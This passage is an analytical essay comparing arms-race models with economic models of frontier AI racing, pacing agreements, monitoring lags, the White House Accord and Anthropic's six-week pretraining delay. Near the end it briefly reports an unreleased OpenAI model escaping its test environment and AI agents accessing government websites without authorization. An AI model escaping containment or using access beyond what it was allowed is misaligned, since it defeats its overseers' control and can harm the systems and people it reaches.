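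These forecasts also show a flaw in regressions that use actual weapon stocks. A researcher who compared US arming in 1961 with the four missiles the Soviet Union actually had would find almost nothing to react to, and might conclude that the causes were domestic. A government can respond only to what it believes its rival has or will have, so declassified forecasts may be a better measure of y than the true numbers.

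### Pressure from within

Some critics reject reaction as an explanation altogether. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who argued in 1990 that research on the histories of individual weapons makes action and reaction a highly dubious explanation, and that states arm mainly to serve the needs of their own armaments policies. Other domestic explanations include interest groups and authoritarian rule.

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, apply a similar argument to the Cold War. They accept that the two superpowers influenced each other but reject the claim that US programmes drove the race. Their study is not a neutral source, since it defends US nuclear modernization and draws heavily on interviews with former officials, some of whom helped to run the policies it discusses. But it cites a 1995 study for the US Department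 of Defense, which concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, while the number of weapons it built depended mainly on its defence industry's need for steady production. If so, a regression on weapon numbers would miss the Soviet reaction in weapon quality.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." This could describe a state that ignores its rival or one that responds to increases but not to cuts. Rattinger adds the second possibility to Richardson's equations. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether Soviet building sped up when American building did.

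Some of the behaviour they describe looks more deliberate than automatic. They argue that treaties which limited missile launchers but not warheads encouraged the Soviet Union to put many warheads on each missile. An optimizing state would shift to whatever a treaty left uncapped, while a state reacting automatically to its rival's numbers would not. But Soviet weapons designers might have wanted these missiles anyway, so the example is suggestive at best.

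Modellers acknowledge that domestic politics matters. Bar-El and colleagues quote a 1995 reply by Brito and Intriligator, who accepted that governments allocate resources through a complex mix of political and bureaucratic behaviour but thought that for this reason "there is some virtue in simplicity." A model can include domestic pressure in a state's goals and costs. In the earlier example where officials felt only 40 per cent of the burden of arms, a race that would otherwise have settled continued up to the budget ceilings.

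This reply is reasonable if researchers can measure such weights independently, for example from who pays for weapons and who profits from making them. If they instead choose the weights to fit the spending record, almost any record will look like the result of deliberate choice.

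## What do models of AI racing find when developers choose their speed?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Leaders of rival firms soon voiced support, but each firm may still fear that others will press ahead if it slows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-maximizing firms would pace themselves without government intervention. Their model is a differential game, like the later arms models, but firms pay nothing to build faster, so only the risk of disaster can restrain them.

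### A race ahead of safety

Let x and y now be the capabilities of two firms, and let u and v be the speeds at which the firms develop them, where zero means pausing and one means racing. Capabilities do not wear out, so dx/dt = u. Safety, which covers alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed σ between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits permanently. The risk may rise as the distance grows, and it never falls. Until a disaster happens, the first firm earns profits at the rate

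e^(αx − βy),

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress hurts it.

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If both pace themselves at speed σ, they face no risk, and their profits grow at the rate σ(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant disaster risk of λ lowers the value of future profits by as much as a fall of λ in their growth rate. When the risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh define λ as the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable, and call it the effective hazard. Both firms are at least as well off pacing as racing if

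**λ ≥ (1 − σ)(α − β).**

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm would abandon the pact. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, and it faces the same disaster risk because the leader's capability determines that risk.

The other cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. By slowing to σ, the firm gives up (1 − σ)α in profit growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as before. In return it avoids the disaster risk for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing down alone is worthwhile if

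**λ > (1 − σ)α.**

The cutoffs differ by (1 − σ)β, which is the benefit a firm gets when its rival slows down too. With α = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard, λ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is level with safety and leads its rival by 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both firms race from then on, the former leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead, and its total payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, so it races if it expects its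 rival to race.

If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the model's formulas give the leader 0.370, so the same slowdown becomes worthwhile. As in a Stag Hunt, each firm prefers to hold back if it can count on the other to do the same.

Restraint also has to start early. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are slightly ahead of safety pause until it catches up, but firms that are far ahead keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued. For example, suppose the risk is 0.9 however far firms are ahead of safety. Two tied firms would then pause if they were 0.05 ahead but keep racing if they were 0.1 ahead.

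Faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience each either favour pacing or have no effect on it. Patience has the opposite effect in Brito's arms model, where patient states hold more weapons because most of a weapon's benefit comes later. In the AI model, if the risk rises with distance, the greatest danger comes later, so patient firms have more reason to avoid it. If the risk is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

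These results require both firms to agree on the risk. In the example, a firm that put λ at 0.4 would see no reason to pace itself, even if its rival put λ at 0.9. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to everyone else. Firms in the model cannot invest in safety, so it leaves out the possibility that safety research needs access to more capable systems and would slow down during a pause.

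### Models that rivals cannot see yet

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability produces neither profit nor risk, and the rival cannot see it.

Two firms can sustain pacing by agreeing that each will race as soon as it sees that the other has raced. If there is a lag L before racing is detected, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − σ)L before its rival responds. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the cheat keeps its higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

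To illustrate, the following table applies their formulas to the earlier example, again with a constant risk at any distance above safety.

| Disaster risk, λ | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Transparency matters most when risk is in the middle range. Firms would race at lower risks even if they could see everything, and would hold back at higher risks even if they could see nothing. Within the middle range, a lag of 0.3 is short enough for firms to hold back at a risk of 0.9 but too long at 0.75. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator that works inside the company. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so firms may still race even when they can see each other clearly.

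The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is doubtful, since a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company that built it. If so, a firm that raced in secret would bear the risk before it earned the profits. That would weaken the temptation to cheat, but make any cheating more dangerous.

### The prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. In the model, three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Five per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe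 at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

Delay helps because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. Gan calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. A lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a minimum level, called its *hurdle*.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together and their chances of winning do not change. The only cost of waiting a month is discounting, so the hurdle is the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing lab differs in two ways. It bears only a third of the harm from the hazard it creates, because the other two labs would lose their stakes too. It also loses ground in the contest whenever it waits. With n labs, its hurdle is

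**nr + (n − 1)κp,**

where p is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. For three labs, this comes to 0.75 per cent without the contest and about 8.3 per cent with it.

| | Hurdle, per cent a month | Research share of compute, per cent | Months to the end point | Probability of catastrophe, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
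| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The common rule cuts the research share by a factor of about 800 but makes the race less than four times as long. This is because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slow lab has far more by the time it reaches the later stages.

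The prize and the uncounted harm reinforce each other. If labs competed for the prize but counted all the harm, they would spend 3.1 per cent of their compute on research. The 50 per cent figure depends on both, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgements. Gan also assumes the research share of 50 per cent and sets κ at whatever value makes racing labs choose that share. The prize's share of final value, the growth of computing power and the discount rate are assumptions too.

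The 69-month result depends on these inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best common research share rises to 0.72 per cent, and Gan's formula gives about 48 months. If a full-speed race takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. If a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed research share. The common rule also maximizes only the labs' joint payoff, so the best pace for the public could be quite different.

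The gap in catastrophe probability between racing and coordination persists under these changes, so it is more credible than either probability alone. Gan is less sure how much of the gap comes from the prize, because removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap if done before removing the uncounted harm, but only 39 per cent if done afterwards.

A single lab can achieve little by itself. If one lab adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. But if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Real releases are late and incomplete, so this is a limiting case.

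Each lab in this model chooses one research share for the whole race and cannot change it in response to the others. The outcome is therefore close to an open-loop equilibrium, and labs cannot use the threat of racing to enforce agreements, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if labs could observe who is ahead or vary their strategies over time.

### The White House Accord

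On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists the four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
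- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee, also independent, to oversee what the other layers find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an agency report, calls it "morally binding" and notes that legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

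Gan predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. Each lab remains free to choose its research share, so its hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent a month. Turning the four layers into law would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed. The audits could reduce risk by making labs work harder on safety, but the labs would use some of the safety gain to go faster. If every lab spent 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed.

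The prediction follows almost directly from the model's structure, in which labs cannot respond to each other. Such labs have no use for information about their rivals, so audits could never slow them by revealing what rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an external evaluator might shorten the time rivals take to notice a secret advance, which could make pacing possible. But the evaluator's findings would have to reach the other companies, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish them.

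The two models also disagree about the effect of better safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, while Gan finds that more productive safety research makes labs race faster and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that keep level with safety run no risk, and they give up less growth by doing so when safety moves faster. Gan's model has no such safe level, and development becomes less dangerous as safety improves, so each month of delay prevents less harm and labs have less reason to wait. Whether the Accord's audits would encourage restraint therefore depends partly on whether there is a recognizable safe level of AI capability at any given time.

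### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model a higher risk favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy wins a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π, and pays a cost I. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of L. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

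leader: πV − (1 − π)L − I

follower: −(1 − π)L

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV exceeds I, however large L is.

If π is 0.8, I is 10 and L is 100, a player wants to deploy first when the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys even though it expects a loss. If L rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

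Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a state that doesn't strike avoids the loss as long as its rival doesn't strike either. The loss then counts only against striking, so a larger loss makes a first strike less attractive.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. In the example with L = 100, a player that thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent would deploy first for any prize. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to hurry. If the follower receives 40 per cent of it, both limits equal 62.5 and the suicide region disappears.

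The cancellation depends on comparing leading with following when somebody is about to deploy. One player's restraint then cannot prevent the disaster and only determines who causes it. If both players waited, the system would become safer, since π rises with the time spent on safety research in Tan's model. The comparison holds that time fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit of an agreement to wait. Tan's result is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race between players who cannot delay each other.

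In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider an earlier choice, in which two states decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that danger, and a state that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely.

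When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest and are fairly certain how capability affects their odds of winning, the formulas give the following results.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

These are the same three regions that Fudenberg and Koh find, although this model leaves out time and uses a different payoff. In both models, restraint becomes possible at one level of danger and certain only at a much higher one. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefit of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

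Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. If one state would win nine times out of ten when both make the same choice, this happens when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7. The stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker one races because it has little to lose.

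Unlike in Tan's comparison, the cost of catastrophe matters here because a state that pauses makes it more likely that the winner is safe. The models therefore differ on whether one side's restraint reduces the shared danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains both cases, since a leader that slows down lowers the risk for both firms, while a follower that does so has no immediate effect on it.

Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutions as signs that states see the danger as growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. This evidence shows rising concern, but not that any government rates the harm at more than 1.6 times the value of winning. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

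### Racing without reaction

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the contest between two countries with a simpler payoff:

x − ψy.

Here x and y are the countries' AI capabilities, and ψ measures how much each country minds its rival's progress. The model's assumption is that safety work slows capability growth, and its conclusion is that both countries will cut safety work to the minimum.

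One more unit of capability is always worth exactly one unit of payoff, whether the rival is far behind or far ahead. Neither country has any reason to change its speed when the other does. If we add the building cost and depreciation from the arms model, each country builds

u = 1/[c(r + δ)]

a year, a formula that contains neither y nor ψ. In Richardson's terms, this is a grievance term with a defence coefficient of zero. It is also the linear case in which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found that monitoring makes no difference.

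Without ψ, the payoff gives safety no value, so a country with no rival would develop just as fast and cut safety just as far. Rivalry determines only how much each country suffers from the other's progress. This is a problem for Catalini and colleagues' conclusion that rivalry causes the race. To explain why competition makes countries less careful, the payoff would have to include the danger, as the other models do.

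Profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a similar form, since their logarithm is αx − βy. The shared risk of disaster gives the firms a reason to respond to each other. Without it, both would race at full speed whatever the other did.

### Cost, fatigue and monitoring

In the arms models, a state that builds faster gives up consumption, whereas developers in the AI models give up nothing directly. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model develop for free, and labs in Gan's model put no value on the customers they could have served with the same compute. The drawback of speed in the AI models is danger, which, unlike the burden of arms, also falls on the rival.

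| | Arms models | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Consumption given up | Risk of losing future profits | A third of the harm from added hazard |
| Fatigue | Wear, and a smaller benefit from each extra weapon | Risk that rises with distance above safety | Greater value of delay at higher speed |
| Upper limit | Budget | Maximum speed | 95 per cent of compute |
| Monitoring | Immediate or absent | Delayed until deployment | None |

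Fatigue is weaker in the models of AI racing. An arsenal built at a steady rate eventually levels off, because more weapons wear out as it grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause lets safety catch up at the speed σ, which reduces the danger much as wear reduces an arsenal. But this speed doesn't increase as the firms get further ahead of safety. If they race, their lead over safety grows without limit until a disaster happens, so the racing equilibrium is a runaway. The race can end in restraint only if the firms decide to slow down.

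In Fudenberg and Koh's model, monitoring can remove the danger entirely, because firms can threaten to switch from pacing to racing as soon as one of them stops pacing. Monitoring achieved less under the linear rule in the arms model, where it cut arsenals by a quarter.

Such a threat works only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a verified pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years that country would need only 5.7 months. This leaves less warning time, which makes cheating harder to deter and requires more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

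In Gan's example, the agreement ends in month 18.9 of the pause, when the warning time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also carry out verified safety research. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and on the same scenario as the model of the three labs. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than any agreement in Gan's example. If the warning time shrinks because computing power grows, a pause that long would probably have to limit the supply of chips as well as the research done on them.

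## How well does the arms-stock model fit AI investment?

A company acquires AI capability indirectly. It buys chips for their computing power, or *compute*, and researchers use some of that compute to make more capable models. Chips, compute or capability could serve as the weapon stock x, and the choice affects the rest of the arms-stock model.

### The stock and its wear

Chips are the most like weapons because a company can count them, pays for them in advance and has to replace them. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so a rival's chip count shows how fast it could advance rather than how far it has advanced. Measuring compute instead accounts for newer chips being faster, but it has the same drawback.

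Capability is closer to what a rival fears, but it has no agreed unit. InfoQ, a technology news service, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common industry measure based on *perplexity*. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The measure would give x and y a scale, but equal steps on it might not mean equal gains in what models can do.

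Chips also lose their value faster than the weapons in the earlier examples. In their accounts for 2025, Alphabet spread the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. These lifetimes imply a δ of about 0.17 to 0.2 a year, compared with 0.1 for the weapons. A trained model does not wear out, but it loses customers when a rival releases a better one. A payoff that depends on the lead already includes this loss through y, so adding it to δ would count it twice.

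### A budget that investors can raise

In the arms models, no state can spend more than its income, but an AI company can do so for as long as investors or lenders cover the gap. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. An AI company's spending limit therefore depends on what investors expect it to earn. A company that seems to be winning can raise more money and extend its lead, whereas in the linear arms games the side that is ahead builds less. A loss of confidence in AI could also lower every company's limit at once.

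### Revenue without a rival

Weapons in Brito's model only use up output, but AI also earns money. Suppose that each unit of the stock brings in ρ a year. The yearly cost of owning a unit then falls from r + δ to r + δ − ρ, and the owner has more to spend. For the earlier state with utility ln C + 0.5(ln x − ln y), the resting stock becomes

x = 0.5N/(r + 1.5δ − 1.5ρ).

With the same numbers as before (N = 100, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.1), revenue has a large effect.

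| Yearly revenue per unit, ρ | Resting stock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.15 | None: the stock grows for ever, eventually by 1.7 per cent a year |

This state does not respond to its rival's stock, so the growth in the last row does not come from a race. Rapid growth in AI spending is therefore weak evidence that companies are reacting to each other.

Revenue per unit would not stay constant in practice, because extra capacity eventually lowers prices. A rival's capacity may also take customers away, and then both companies build more if they can observe each other's capacity, as in Reynolds's capacity game. If they build because they fear falling behind, observing each other leads them to build less. AI companies probably both compete for customers and fear falling behind, so we cannot tell from the arms models alone whether transparency would slow them down.

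### Discoveries that spread and research that compounds

Nobody acquires a missile by reading about one, but AI developers learn from published research and can train a model on the outputs of a rival's, which is called *distillation*. Suppose that the company behind closes a share ω of the gap each year in this way. Suppose also that capable models speed up research, so that each unit of capability adds η units a year. A lead then fades at the rate δ + ω − η, and in the open-loop version of the lead game each company builds

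u = s/[c(r + δ + ω − η)].

The table uses the earlier values of s, c, r and δ, with ω = 0.15 and η = 0.05.

| | Yearly rate at which a lead fades | Each side's yearly building | Each side's resting stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms model | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Discoveries spread | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Capability speeds up research | 0.05 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.2 | 24 |

When discoveries spread, a lead is worth less because rivals soon benefit from them too. A company that slows down also loses less, because its rivals' discoveries help it close part of the gap. If companies learn to block distillation, ω falls and each has more reason to invest.

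Compounding research has the opposite effect. If η exceeds δ, capability keeps growing even when nobody invests, so the race has no resting point. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI already helps with tasks such as writing code to filter training data, but cannot yet build its own successor without people. On this account, η is above zero, but its size is uncertain, and the model's long-run results depend heavily on that size.

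### A lead, a level or a finish line

In the lead game, each addition to a lead is worth slightly less than the one before. But customers may mostly choose whichever model ranks first. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models two developers who choose how much to invest and are rewarded by rank. If a small lead wins most of the reward, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that whatever amounts the two developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its own.

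An example using the paper's formulas shows why. Suppose the total reward is 1, each unit of investment costs 1, and the ranking's sharpness is twice the cutoff for an equilibrium. If two developers are tied, each can gain about 2 in reward for every 1 it adds in investment, so neither stays at the tie. If one invests nothing, the other does best to invest 0.22. The first then earns 0.15 but could earn 0.41 by investing twice as much as the leader, so it starts investing again. Richardson's coefficients cannot describe a rival that alternates between investing nothing and overtaking the leader.

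If only the lead on some known date matters, both sides build faster as that date approaches. With r + δ = 0.15, a unit built ten years before the date is worth 22 per cent of one built at the end. But if capability compounds faster than 15 per cent a year, early investment is worth most, which is a reason to spend heavily long before any such date is in sight.

Some developers have also proposed a target level, in the form of a ceiling. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It discusses AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, which need not lead to the same choice. Companies decide how many chips to buy, while governments decide whether to restrict chip exports or require safety tests. Eisner's question about whose preferences a model represents is therefore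 harder to answer for AI than for weapons. Gan acknowledges that the model of a verified pause does not solve for the choices of companies and governments together.

### Fixed actions and chosen ones

Some researchers still model AI competition without letting the two sides choose their effort as events unfold. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders who both use AI, and cite Richardson as a forerunner. Both sides' capabilities change over time, but each side's actions stay constant, and Nagaraj and Lee do not compute a feedback equilibrium.

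Holding each side's actions constant is a reasonable simplification for studying which kinds of defence last. In the model, detection has to keep up with the attacker's current capability, whereas removing a dangerous function from a system protects it against every later attacker. But the model cannot predict how either side would respond to new costs or information. The different kinds of model make the following predictions for rival AI developers.

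| Event | Fixed actions | Richardson's equations | Lead game with linear feedback rules | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer slows down | Rival carries on as before | Rival slows slightly as the gap opens | Rival slows slightly, or changes its rule if it learns that the other's costs or goals have changed | Rival may slow down too or keep racing, depending on what it expects |
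| A rival's progress becomes visible | No change | No change | Both build less | Restraint becomes easier to sustain |
| Chips become dearer | No change | No change unless the modeller alters the coefficients | Both build less | No change, because speed costs nothing |

The lead game also predicts what happens if chips become more expensive for only one side, as export controls might make them. If that side's building costs double in the open-loop example, it builds 1.2 units a year instead of 2, and its rival cuts back to 1.6. The rival's own costs haven't changed, but it builds less because it is now ahead and values a further lead less.

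A price rise that everyone expects would be a better test of whether companies plan. The yearly cost of owning a chip with price q is (r + δ)q − dq/dt, because a rise in price offsets part of the interest and wear. With q = 1, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the cost is 0.25 if the price is steady. If the price will rise by 10 per cent over the year, the cost falls to 0.15, so a company that looks ahead buys early and then cuts back. Neither fixed actions nor Richardson's equations would produce this rush to buy. A rush would show that companies respond to future prices, but not that they respond to each other.

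### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and Amodei disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost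 time.

In the model's terms, Anthropic postponed one large investment in capability by six weeks while others continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

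*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements may be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead over a competitor without greatly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic's other experiment could have a larger effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on future capabilities. Each wait slows the compounding that η represents. Lifland projects that following this rule throughout the rapid automation of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates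 would cause delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are all median estimates, and Lifland stresses that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

Rivals' spending is unlikely to show whether they reacted to the delay. In the earlier feedback game, each side builds 1.5 units a year. If one side stopped building for six weeks, it would end up 0.17 units short, and its rival would then build only 0.6 per cent more slowly. Ordinary changes in chip deliveries would hide a difference that small.

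The announcement may matter more than the lost time if it changes what rivals expect. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that comes to believe its rival will hold back may do best to hold back too. OpenAI's essay appeared on the same day, but it may not have been such a response, because OpenAI had already slowed down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company paused training again in September, after AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and held back a new model. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, or both companies may have been responding to similar dangers and political pressure.

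Rivals' next moves will be ambiguous in the same way. A company that delays its next training run may have found its own safety problem, and one that goes ahead may be following a plan it made months earlier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether even Anthropic's pause was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Rivals' reaction to a surprise, such as an extension of the delay in January, would be more informative, especially if evaluators inside the companies could see whether plans changed.

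Anthropic has argued that a pause would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions when he spoke to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns.

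The commercial cost of slowing down is also unclear. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause carried a real competitive cost, and *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that the two companies' pledges unsettled some customers. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei's announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little or that it would prevent an expensive accident, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

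Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front also induce others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects can occur at once because safety and capability are separate stocks, and a rival can respond to each. Anthropic's example reduces the danger only if rivals' response on safety outweighs their response on capability.

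### Is it a race at all?

Some scholars reject the comparison with an arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence, because China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

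Calling AI investment an arms race can also do political damage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how US party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and then cut back rules that might slow deployment. Differential games of arms accumulation do not support the zero-sum description, because even states that care only about their lead both gain if both build less.

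One reply is that AI competition is part of an existing rivalry between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races between rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, but it leaves open whether the US-China case is a real arms race or ordinary modernization.

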